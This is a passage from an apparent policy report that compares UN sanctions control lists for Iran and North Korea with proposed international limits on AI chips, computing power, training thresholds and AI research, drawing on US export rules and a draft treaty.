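Buyers can also use any published limit to choose goods that fall just outside it. The NSG's 2006 entry does not cover steel with a strength of 2,000 megapascals, but by the formula above, a rotor made from it would have a top speed only about 1 percent lower than one made from steel at the limit. The list would also not cover a frequency changer accurate to 0.2 percent, even if it could run a centrifuge.

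Buyers for both programs sought goods of this kind. In April 2003 a German dealer shipped 22 tonnes of aluminum tubing bound for North Korea, although German officials had told the firm it needed a license. French and German authorities had the cargo unloaded in Egypt. The alloy typically breaks at about 310 megapascals, far below the NSG's control threshold of 460, but it is strong enough for a centrifuge's outer casing, which does not spin.

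A catch-all clause bans an unlisted item when it would help a prohibited program. The NSG's guidelines already asked members to require a license for any unlisted item that "may be intended" for use in making a nuclear explosive. Resolution 1737 contained a binding catch-all for Iran from the start.

A binding duty to stop unlisted goods from reaching North Korea came much later than the one for Iran. Resolution 2094 of March 2013 only "calls upon and allows" states to stop them. Resolution 2270 of March 2016 made this binding and extended it to almost anything that could directly strengthen North Korea's armed forces. The next year, resolution 2397 banned industrial machinery outright, which made many of the finer technical limits irrelevant for North Korea.

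A catch-all clause depends on the government applying it, because the exporting state decides whether an item would contribute to a prohibited program. Officials must work out who the customer is and what the item can do, often from a vague invoice. According to the committee's 2016 list, a frequency changer may be sold as a motor drive, a power supply or electronic test equipment. A government that does not want to investigate can truthfully report that it never determined that an item would contribute to such a program.

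Customs officers have the more basic problem of identifying banned goods, which Takeuchi (2020) describes in *Smart Language* from experience on the North Korea panel of experts. Customs systems sort cargo by the Harmonized System, an international scheme of six-digit codes with about 5,300 product descriptions. Before December 2017 the Council did not attach codes to its bans on goods, so governments chose their own, and their choices differed. Resolution 2397 gave the first two digits for some goods, which Takeuchi regards as progress but still too coarse. Even with a full code, an officer would need the manufacturer's specification or a laboratory test to tell whether a steel bar meets the NSG entry, because the code does not give the bar's tensile strength.

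### Buying listed goods with permission

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran could buy goods on the NSG lists legally, one purchase at a time. Resolution 2231 created a procurement channel for this, which opened in January 2016. Its main steps were:

1. The exporting state sent the Council a proposal that described the goods, the buyer and the intended use.
2. The Council passed it to the Procurement Working Group, made up of Iran and the six powers that had signed the agreement, with the European Union as coordinator.
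3. The group had 20 working days to review the proposal, or 30 if a member asked for more time. Any member could object.
4. A favorable recommendation returned to the Council and took effect after five working days, unless the Council adopted a resolution to reject it.

The last step reversed the usual effect of the veto. A permanent member that favored a sale could veto its rejection, while a member that opposed the sale had to object earlier, in the working group. After delivery, Iran had to let the exporting state check how the buyer used dual-use goods, and let the IAEA visit the places where trigger-list goods were used. Missile goods were outside the channel and needed the Council's own approval until October 2023.

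The Council kept the channel's lists more current than those for North Korea. It adopted the November 2016 NSG editions on August 1, 2017, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Updates Lists of Items* (2017), and the North Korea committee adopted them later that year.

The channel handled little trade. Governments submitted a few dozen proposals in its first three years and won approval for most of them. Banks and exporters were wary of Iran from the start. In May 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement and began restoring its own sanctions. Under those sanctions, a foreign company could lose its American business over a sale that the Council had approved. The return of the UN sanctions in September 2025 ended the channel.

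Even so, the channel solved a problem with ordinary bans. A country of 80 million people has legitimate uses for pumps, valves and machine tools, and under resolution 1737 sellers had to guess whether a buyer's use was legitimate. Once the channel was in place, selling a listed item without approval was a violation whatever the buyer wanted it for, so investigators did not have to prove a purpose.

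### The states outside the clubs

When the Council adopted the lists, the NSG had 45 members and the MTCR 34, while the UN had 192, so most governments had to enforce rules they had not helped write. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 100 mostly developing countries, had objected to such supplier groups for years. At its summit in Havana in September 2006, it called for export controls negotiated by all states and complained of undue restrictions on technology exports to developing countries. Many members suspected that the controls served the suppliers' commercial interests as well as international security.

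Legally, the lists bind non-members because the Council adopted them, and the Council was free to take only what it wanted, as it did with Iran. On missiles, China was in the same position as the critics. The IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (2006) names China among the governments behind the nuclear trigger list, but China has never been a member of the MTCR and still voted to make the MTCR's list binding.

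The reply is weaker for the smaller states, which had neither a seat in the clubs nor a veto in the Council. Under the NSG's guidelines, adherence by all states "would be welcome", but a state that adheres gains no vote on the next revision. The objection probably never became a revolt because non-members had to apply the lists only to trade with Iran and North Korea, and could go on trading with everyone else as before. In 2016 the North Korea committee was careful to state that its stricter limits set no precedent for other export controls.

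### Why the lists were ready to use

The main benefit of using an existing list was speed. Suppliers had settled the NSG's entries over many years, with engineers debating technical limits in units such as megapascals and hertz. The Council's diplomats could not have repeated that work between a nuclear test on a Monday and a vote that Saturday.

States can build a control list without relying on an established export control club. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 39 states coordinated export controls on Russia and Belarus. Bromley and Wezeman, in *Multilateral arms embargoes*, report that these states gradually went well beyond the established clubs' lists. But they already agreed on the target, and their coalition rests on political commitments. Its list binds no one outside the coalition. The UN sanctions on Iran and North Korea bound every state, and they needed the votes of Russia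 and China.

Wide agreement among suppliers also helped after the vote. Licensing offices in NSG countries already knew the lists, and the group included most of the countries that made the goods. If a large producer had stayed out of the group, its companies could have taken the orders that others refused, and its government would have had to learn the lists.

The technical limits also had to stay stable long enough for the UN to use them. Since 2006 the NSG has lowered its limit for maraging steel from 2,050 to 1,950 megapascals, a change of about 5 percent, so an edition several years old still covers most of what matters. Machine tools improve faster, and the group had to rewrite parts of the machine tool entry in 2005 to keep up. AI chips change faster still, and the United States and China have not agreed on a list of them that the Council could use.

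## Writing a control list for AI chips and computing power

The existing text closest to a control list for AI is entry 3A090 of the US export regulations, which defines the AI chips that American law restricts. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, writes the entry and issues the licenses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is the most detailed text on limiting how chips are used. A diplomat drafting a list for the Security Council would probably begin with these two texts, much as the Council began with the suppliers' lists in 2006.

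Unlike centrifuge parts, AI chips are dangerous only in large numbers. A control list therefore has to define the chip and also limit how much computing power a buyer gathers.

### What a list could name

Finished chips are the obvious first entry, because a ban would need only a few companies to cooperate. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Most AI chips come from versions of a single TSMC process, which perhaps two or three factories can run. Chips typically stay useful for only a few years, so a state that lost its suppliers would gradually fall behind.

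High-bandwidth memory, a more specialized target, consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Two or three companies dominate production. Without it, a country that learned to make fast processors would still struggle to build good AI chips. Some chipmaking machines have even fewer suppliers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

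The draft treaty treats chipmaking machines more strictly than chips, because a country could join the treaty, build a factory, then withdraw and still have a supply of chips for many years. Members could normally sell each other chips, but selling machines would need the consent of the whole Executive Council.

The draft would require members to get authorization before selling non-members any chip made with a 28-nanometer or more advanced process. This would extend well beyond AI to the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, making the rule closer to the later sanctions on North Korea's whole economy than to a list of weapons goods.

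A government can also rent computing power over the internet, which leaves customs officers with no cargo to inspect. But the owner of a data center can cut off a customer at once, whereas an exporter usually cannot switch off chips it has already sold. Scher and colleagues would let non-members rent chips that the treaty's inspectors monitor, but they mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

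Model weights would be the hardest item to control. A trillion weights take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security created an entry, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of certain advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The entry was part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced and formally rescinded in November 2026.

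The United States has still used export controls against AI models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used them to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned on July 1. The order could work because Anthropic is an American company that keeps its weights private and could stop offering the models. The same order would do nothing about weights already published or stolen.

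### The American chip entry

The full text of entry 3A090 appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It gives each chip a score called total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second) × (bits in each input number)

The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. Counted this way, an H100 can do 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 989 × 16 = 15,824. The chip works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so the score stays about the same. A manufacturer therefore can't get a meaningfully lower score by quoting the speed in another format.

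The strictest part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, less than a third of the H100's score. If that were the only test, a company could avoid it by dividing one large chip into several small ones, each scoring under 4,800, and selling them as a set. The entry therefore also tests performance density, which is the score divided by the area of the chip's processor in square millimeters. A chip that scores only 1,600 still falls under 3A090.a if its density is 5.92 or more, which means its processor measures about 270 square millimeters or less. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.

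A second part, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker chips for data centers, and exporters can ship some of them under license exceptions. Neither part covers chips for other uses, such as gaming, if they score below 4,800. A third part covers high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimeter.

The entry also deals with the identification problem that customs officers face with steel bars. An officer cannot see a chip's speed, but the factory that made it knows the design. When a chip factory exports an advanced processor, American law presumes that it falls under 3A090.a. The factory can rebut this if an approved designer vouches for the chip's scores, or if the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion) and the factory or an approved company packaged it. The factory can estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the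 number of transistors its process fits into a square millimeter. A UN list could copy this rule, since there are few such factories and they already keep the necessary records.

But chip designers have found ways around the limits. The first version of the entry, in October 2022, covered only chips with both a score of at least 4,800 and connections to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for Chinese customers, with slower connections but nearly the same processing speed. The Federal Register rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that version with the present tests. In the meantime, the Chinese company DeepSeek had bought H800s, and it later used 2,048 of them to train its V3 model.

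Nvidia then designed the H20. It does 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. The lower category begins at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2, so the H20 fell just outside it. The chip also moves data to and from memory faster than an H100 does, which matters a great deal for running a finished model. The US government began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 and agreed a few months later to grant them.

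Chips that fall under the limits are still useful in large numbers. About 134,000 H20s would match the nominal speed of the example program's 20,000 H100s, though they would need far more space and power. A list that only defined forbidden chips would let the state buy them. Counting a buyer's total in H100-equivalents would close that gap.

### American rules and sales to China in late 2026

The United States has loosened its limits on selling chips to China and tightened its limits on selling them to Chinese companies abroad. Until January 2026, license applications to export chips like the H100 to China faced a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule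 names two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X scores about 20,900, which suggests that officials set the limit to fit products they had already decided to allow.

The exporter must show that the sales will not delay American orders, and may ship China at most half as many units of a product as it ships to American customers. An independent American laboratory must also test samples from each shipment. Unlike the nuclear lists, the rule therefore limits how many chips can be sold as well as defining which chips it covers.

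On November 17, 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped the chip shipments to China that this policy allows. Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips there in the latest quarter and left China out of its next forecast. At the H100's 2025 price, that sum would buy about 77,000 chips, nearly four times the example program's stock. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) describes the licenses as part of an arrangement between Washington and Beijing whose future is now in doubt.

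Other rules apply to customers even outside their home country. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the Bureau confirmed on May 31 that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a license too. The same applies to companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo, including Iran, North Korea and Russia.

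A rule that took effect on November 19 extends this to rented computing. It requires a license for AI chips bound for any data center in the world that will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to such companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the limit at a combined score of 12 million, or about 758 H100s. Data centers that share work over a network count as one, so a provider cannot avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. If a data center takes on such customers later, its owner or operator must get a license then.

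The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. It also requires licenses for chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the Bureau sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the exporter reports the sales.

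A UN drafter could borrow some tested wording from these rules, particularly the combined score and the treatment of linked data centers. But the rules have changed repeatedly since 2022, partly as relations between Washington and Beijing shifted. A UN committee that decides by consensus could not revise a list that often.

### The limits in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues would limit both chips and training. Under Article V, any group of connected chips with more computing power or more memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The memory limit would help cover chips like the H20. Fourteen of the original H20s have only about as much computing power as two H100s, but they have more memory than 16 H100s.

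Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters, and would update the register every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips and would count broken chips as working ones until inspectors certified their destruction. Article VI would extend the monitoring to factories, so inspectors could follow each new chip from production to installation. Factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

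Under Article IV, a developer planning to use more than 10²² FLOP for training would have to submit its code and data in advance and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The article would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP but allow exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars. For further training of existing models, the limit would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP, because many of these models were already trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and their weights are freely available.

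The limit on chips reinforces the limits on training. An H100 can do about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Sixteen of them running at half that speed, which the draft calls realistic but optimistic, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second together. At that rate, someone with an undeclared but legal set of chips could reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision starts, in about 7.3 days, but would need about two years to reach 10²⁴, where the ban starts.

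Under the same assumptions, the example program's 20,000 H100-equivalents would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 14 hours. The earlier estimate of a day and a half assumed 16-bit numbers and 40 percent of top speed. The table compares the draft's thresholds with those in actual laws.

| Training computation (FLOP) | Source of the threshold | Effect above it | Time for the example program |
|---|---|---|---|
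| 10²² | Draft treaty | Approval and monitoring | 8 minutes |
| 10²³ | Draft treaty | Ban on further training of existing models | 1.4 hours |
| 10²⁴ | Draft treaty | Ban on training | 14 hours |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | Developer must notify the European Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents | 6 days |
| 10²⁶ | US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025 | Developer had to report training and safety tests | 58 days |
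| 10²⁶ | California's frontier AI law of 2025 | Developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents | 58 days |

These laws use computation to decide which developers must answer questions, not to ban models, so a threshold that is somewhat too low only creates some paperwork for a company. A ban needs much stronger evidence that the models above the threshold are dangerous, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous model. They chose a low threshold because they consider setting it too high a far worse error. By their count, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025.

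The November rule on rented computing looks lenient compared with the draft. With 758 H100s, a Chinese company could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 15 days without triggering the American license requirement. The American rule is meant to keep Chinese developers behind American ones, whereas the draft would stop both.

### How a fixed threshold ages

If better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability threefold each year, that computation falls by a factor of 27 in three years. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP at the end of that period would match one that previously required 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's training used. A threshold fixed at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore permit much more capable models than it did three years earlier.

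In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computation needed for a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months. That is a fall of nearly threefold a year, so threefold is a reasonable guess. Their range ran from five to 14 months. After three years at the slow end of that range, 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took about 6 × 10²⁴ at the start, and at the fast end, what took about 1.5 × 10²⁶. That range is too wide for anyone to responsibly fix a threshold for a decade.

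The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs that use more than about a third of the computation behind DeepSeek-V3. If the computation needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, developers could match DeepSeek-V3 within that limit after about a year. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, which should slow the decline if governments can enforce the restriction. The head of the treaty's technical body could lower the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. A longer change would need consensus in the Executive Council.

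*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly. The panel would follow a broad set of capability tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computation than its predecessors. This would at least tie the threshold to evidence, but it would depend on developers disclosing how much computation they had used, which a secret program would not do.

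The UN's record is a reason to lower AI thresholds on an automatic schedule. The committee on North Korea still uses nuclear lists from 2016 because every change needs consensus. If an AI threshold fell by two-thirds each year unless the Council voted to keep it, a single reluctant member could not preserve an outdated limit. But the same member could block a correction if the schedule proved too strict.

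Some proposals would instead raise the threshold over time. Belfield describes 10²⁶ FLOP as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny and expects it to rise so that it continues to affect only the few largest models. A rising threshold makes sense if the main worry is what an unprecedented model might do, but less so if the worry is a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, which gets cheaper to produce every year. Belfield projects that the largest training run could use 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030. The example program would need about 320 years to match that. A threshold that rose with the largest runs would soon exclude it, so sanctions on outlier states need one that falls over time.

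As chips get faster, a fixed limit on the score of individual chips covers more ordinary products. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, scores about 5,300, so the American limit covered it in 2023. Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China. A UN list would need to raise its chip limit from time to time to avoid restricting home computers, and lower its training threshold as algorithms improve.

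### Scattered training and the use of finished models

A state could also split its chips among several sites and train one model across all of them. The sites would have to exchange updates over a network, which is slower than training in one building, but developers are getting better at it. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that several groups of perhaps 5,000 chips could together carry out a large training run. The example program could do this with four sites.

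Spreading chips across several sites matters mainly because it makes them harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate a data center with around 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about 1,000, and expect difficulty below 100. Four sites of 5,000 would fall into the uncertain range, so Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onward instead of searching for buildings. A sanctions list could support this tracking by requiring sellers to record serial numbers and final locations.

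They also propose a physical limit on connections. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volume of data that training across sites requires. Inspectors would need access to the chips to install and check such a limit, so it would suit a country that had agreed to cooperate but would not help against the example program before inspectors got in.

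Training thresholds also miss the computation that a developer uses after training. Many current models work through a problem at length before answering, and they generally do better on hard problems when given more computation to do so. Two users can therefore get quite different results from the same model. Scher and Thiergart accept that agreements may eventually have to cover the running of models as well as their initial training.

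By a rough calculation, the example program could run about 400,000 copies of a large AI model without training anything. Suppose it obtained a model that uses 100 billion weights to produce each token, a word or piece of a word. Each token would take about 2 × 10¹¹ operations. Even at a tenth of their top speed, 20,000 H100s could produce about 20 million tokens a second, or 50 a second for each copy. A limit on chips would cover this work, while a training threshold would not, however dangerous the work was. This is a good reason to make chips the core of a control list and use training thresholds as a supplement.

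### Who could agree on the list

The nuclear control list that the Security Council adopted in 2006 came from a supplier group that included both the United States and China. No existing supplier group has the right members to write one for AI chips.

| Group | Goods | Members | China | Russia | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear | 48 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones | 35 | No | Yes | No |
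| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | No | Yes | No |

The Wassenaar Arrangement would be the natural body to write the list if subject matter were the only test, because its dual-use list already covers electronics and computers. It began in 1996 as a successor to the West's Cold War export controls. Its members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States, which are home to the leading makers of chipmaking machines and high-bandwidth memory. But it decides by consensus, and its members have found it hard to agree on new controls since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. In 2023, several members began adopting matching national controls on chipmaking and quantum technology outside the group.

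For now, the United States fills much of the gap through its own law. Its foreign direct product rule claims authority over certain chips made abroad with American technology, including TSMC's. Morrison Foerster notes that the November rule keeps this claim worldwide for AI chips. This is an effective way to regulate a factory in Taiwan, but it depends on American leverage over suppliers, and other governments did not vote for it.

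The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues does not solve the problem either, because it leaves the precise definitions of AI chips and chipmaking machines to annexes that governments would still have to negotiate. The formula in entry 3A090 could supply part of those definitions, because the calculation is the same whoever made the chip. China might accept the formula but refuse to adopt the American entry by name, since Washington wrote it to hold back Chinese companies. Since 2021 China has also sponsored resolutions in the UN General Assembly against undue restrictions on technology for peaceful uses.

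China's cooperation matters because China makes its own AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of US export controls, told Congress that the Chinese company Huawei could produce at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's Ascend 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so the example program would need around 25,000 of them, an eighth of that output. Controls by the United States and its allies could keep the state from buying Nvidia's chips, but only the Chinese government could stop Huawei from selling it an entire data center.

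## Bans on training and scientific cooperation

A state that has obtained centrifuges or AI chips still needs people who can make them work. Abdul Qadeer Khan, whose network later supplied Iran and North Korea, learned about centrifuges in the 1970s at a Dutch firm that did development work for Urenco, the European enrichment company. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers. A ban on exporting centrifuge parts would not have stopped him. The Security Council's first sanctions on Iran and on North Korea restricted technical help as well as goods.

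### From advice on listed goods to whole subjects

In paragraph 8(c) of resolution 1718, the UN Security Council (2006) told states to stop their nationals, and anyone on their territory, from giving North Korea training, advice or other technical help with the weapons and related goods that the resolution bans. So a company may neither sell North Korea a listed machine tool nor send someone to repair one. The clause also covers help that North Koreans give to others, because their engineers had worked on missiles abroad.

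Paragraph 6 of Security Council resolution 1737 on Iran is binding and bans training and technical assistance related to the forbidden goods. Paragraph 17 extends to university education, but there the Council only "calls upon" states to "exercise vigilance and prevent specialized teaching or training of Iranian nationals" in disciplines that would contribute to sensitive nuclear work or delivery systems. By the Council's usual convention, "calls upon" creates no legal duty. Yet in paragraph 19, as printed in the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006), the Council "decides" that states must report what they have done about paragraph 17, so reporting was mandatory even though the measure itself was not clearly required.

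In March 2016, the Council adopted a binding ban on specialized teaching for North Koreans. Paragraph 17 of resolution 2270 "decides" that states shall prevent such teaching in disciplines that "could" contribute to the nuclear program or its delivery systems. The Iranian clause used "would". The United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2016) lists the subjects as advanced physics, "advanced computer simulation and related computer sciences", geospatial navigation, and nuclear, aerospace and aeronautical engineering. Computing is included because weapons designers use simulation to model explosions and missile flight. The European Union's version, which Better Regulation reproduces, uses "would", so European universities have a little more room to admit a student.

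Nine months later, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2321 (2016)* (2016) added advanced materials science and four more branches of engineering. Its paragraph 11 went much further and suspended scientific and technical cooperation with anyone "officially sponsored by or representing" North Korea. The state runs the country's universities and laboratories, so that describes nearly every North Korean scientist. The exemptions depend on the field:

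- Medical exchanges may continue.
- Work in nuclear science, aerospace or advanced manufacturing needs the sanctions committee's approval.
- In every other field, the foreign government decides for itself whether the work would help the nuclear or missile programs. If it finds that it would not, it notifies the committee in advance and may go ahead.

A joint AI project would normally fall into the last group. A government that saw no link to weapons could allow it without anyone else's consent.

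### How governments applied the clauses

Under a screening scheme the United Kingdom introduced in 2007, people from most foreign countries need a security certificate before they can start postgraduate work in certain sensitive subjects. A 2012 US law denies visas to Iranians who want to study for a career in Iran's nuclear or energy sectors. In February 2015 the University of Massachusetts Amherst cited that law when it closed several science and engineering programs to Iranians. It reversed the decision within weeks, after protests and advice from the State Department that the law did not require a blanket ban.

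The Dutch government chose a blanket ban and defended it through three courts. It amended its 2007 sanctions rules to bar all Iranian nationals from five nuclear sites and from parts of master's programs at technical universities. Kernenergie in Nederland's *Iraanse studenten en gevoelige informatie* lists the sites as the research reactors at Delft and Petten, the Borssele power plant, Urenco, and the waste storage company COVRA. A student, a doctoral candidate and a professor, all of Iranian origin, sued the state together with a group called Iranian Students. They argued that the rules were discriminatory, stigmatizing, unnecessary and ineffective, according to berthub.eu's *Gerechtshof*, a press release on the case.

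The district court in The Hague struck down the rules on February 3, 2010. Kernenergie in Nederland reports that the court found that they conflicted with Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits discrimination. The government issued a slightly altered version and appealed. It wrote to the lower house of parliament that resolution 1737 obliged states to prevent the teaching, although paragraph 17 only called on them to do so. The appeal court ruled against the government on April 26, 2011, holding that the UN had never called for such an exclusion. The Supreme Court also ruled against it on December 14, 2012.

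Two months later the newspaper *Trouw* reported that universities were still keeping Iranians out of some courses. In the parliamentary exchange that followed, the education minister, Jet Bussemaker, answered that the newspaper had overlooked work the cabinet already had under way (van Dijk, Van Meenen and Bussemaker, 2013, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*). The new rule, introduced that November, requires an exemption permit for anyone seeking highly specialized knowledge that could help Iran's nuclear program, as the foreign minister explained in *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (Ministerie van Buitenlandse Zaken, 2013). It applies to students and researchers of every nationality, according to the official gazette, the Staatscourant (2013).

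The Dutch state could therefore still protect centrifuge knowledge, but it could no longer decide access by nationality. Under the new rule, officials have to assess applicants individually. This takes more work but is also better security, since Iran could just as well recruit a student from another country.

A Dutch court would have found the North Korean clause harder to set aside. The clause is binding and singles out North Korean nationals, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives Charter duties priority over other treaties. European judges have been reluctant to read Council resolutions as overriding basic rights, but a government would still have had a much stronger argument than the Dutch government had in 2010.

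### Joint papers and North Korea's AI research

Scientific papers leave a public record of cooperation. In 2018 Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, an American research institute, collected 1,304 publications that North Korean scientists wrote with foreign colleagues between 1958 and April 2018. Most of the foreign partners were in China. Pollack and LaFoy found that at least 100 of the papers, about 8 percent, covered topics with a use in weapons programs or other military work.

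That figure shows that cooperation on sensitive subjects was fairly common, but it is a poor measure of sanctions violations. Most of the period came before the November 2016 suspension, and a paper from 2017 may describe experiments that ended earlier. Readers also cannot tell from a joint paper who taught whom. But the count would miss the most deliberate violations, because scientists who know they are breaking sanctions can leave a name off the paper.

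Hyuk Kim, also at the James Martin Center, used published papers and state media to survey North Korea's AI research in January 2024. The country set up an AI research institute in 2013. North Korean scientists had worked on checking whether people wore masks correctly during the pandemic, on keeping nuclear reactors safe, and on a war game that used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error. Some had published with colleagues abroad, including in China.

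The UN clauses already cover some of this work. Teaching reinforcement learning for war games to a North Korean could plausibly count as teaching "related computer sciences", and a joint paper on reactor safety would probably need the committee's approval as nuclear science. But each case depends on whether the work could help the nuclear or missile programs. Joint research on a very capable general-purpose model would be allowed if a government saw no such link. The clauses also don't stop North Koreans from reading published research.

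### A ban on the research itself

The UN clauses try to keep existing knowledge from one country, whereas Article VIII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would stop anyone, including Americans and Chinese, from producing certain new knowledge. It would restrict work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training that evades the treaty's limits (for instance by using many scattered sites), on making AI chips, and on designing faster or more efficient ones. Research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

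An office in the treaty's technical body would divide restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work, which they would outlaw. Paragraph 4, which most closely resembles the UN clauses, would bar members from funding, hosting, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research, supplying tools or chips for it, or arranging collaboration on it. The list is long because AI work is easy to divide among countries. A company in one country could hire an engineer in another to operate chips in a third, and the draft would make all three governments responsible.

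The main argument for Article VIII is that limits on computing power weaken as methods improve, sometimes suddenly. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2. Another such advance would let a training run at the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP match one that now needs 7.2 × 10²⁴. That is more than the roughly 5 × 10²⁴ used to train gpt-oss-120B, an open model OpenAI released in 2025.

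The Security Council has ordered a state to stop research before. Resolution 1737 required Iran to suspend enrichment, "including research and development", with the IAEA to verify the suspension. Inspectors could do that partly because enrichment research needs centrifuges and uranium, which they already knew how to count, whereas much AI research needs only a few chips.

### How inspectors might find forbidden research

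*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods that could help governments check such a ban. Whistleblower programs, interviews, ordinary intelligence work and signed statements from employees are close to ready. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program, for example, pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has awarded more than $2 billion since 2010. Most methods for checking what chips are doing need more development.

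A ban on AI research would be hardest to enforce against small experiments. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that developers had worked out about half of the new methods used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents, or around 10²¹ FLOP. Eight H100s running at half speed on 8-bit numbers could do that much computation in about a day and a half. Both the number of chips and the amount of training fall below the limits at which the draft treaty's monitoring begins, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

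Ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones, so a secret team would eventually want a big data center to test them. Scher suggests that inspectors review the code for training runs at monitored sites and look for undisclosed methods. This would make stolen time on a legal data center much less useful, but it would not help against a state that has its own hidden data center.

The other difficulty is that AI systems are taking over more of the research. Scher expects them to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. An AI system is easy to copy, and it can't blow the whistle on its employer or fail an interview as a person might, though monitoring it raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring people. Once a state has a system that can do the research, a ban on teaching its citizens achieves very little, and the agreement has to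 rely mainly on controls on model weights and chips.

### AI experts and nuclear experts

For now, few enough people have the critical expertise that some monitoring is possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, and think that a few hundred of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban aimed at the companies' technical staff could be fairly precise, but a ban on teaching AI would have to cover those tens of millions, which would be hopeless.

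Nuclear weapons knowledge was secret from the start. Under the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about bomb design is classified as soon as someone produces it, even outside government. AI researchers, by contrast, have put many of their field's essential methods online, along with working code. A sanctions regime could restrict the spread of future methods, but the example program's engineers could already read most of what they needed to repeat GPT-4's training.

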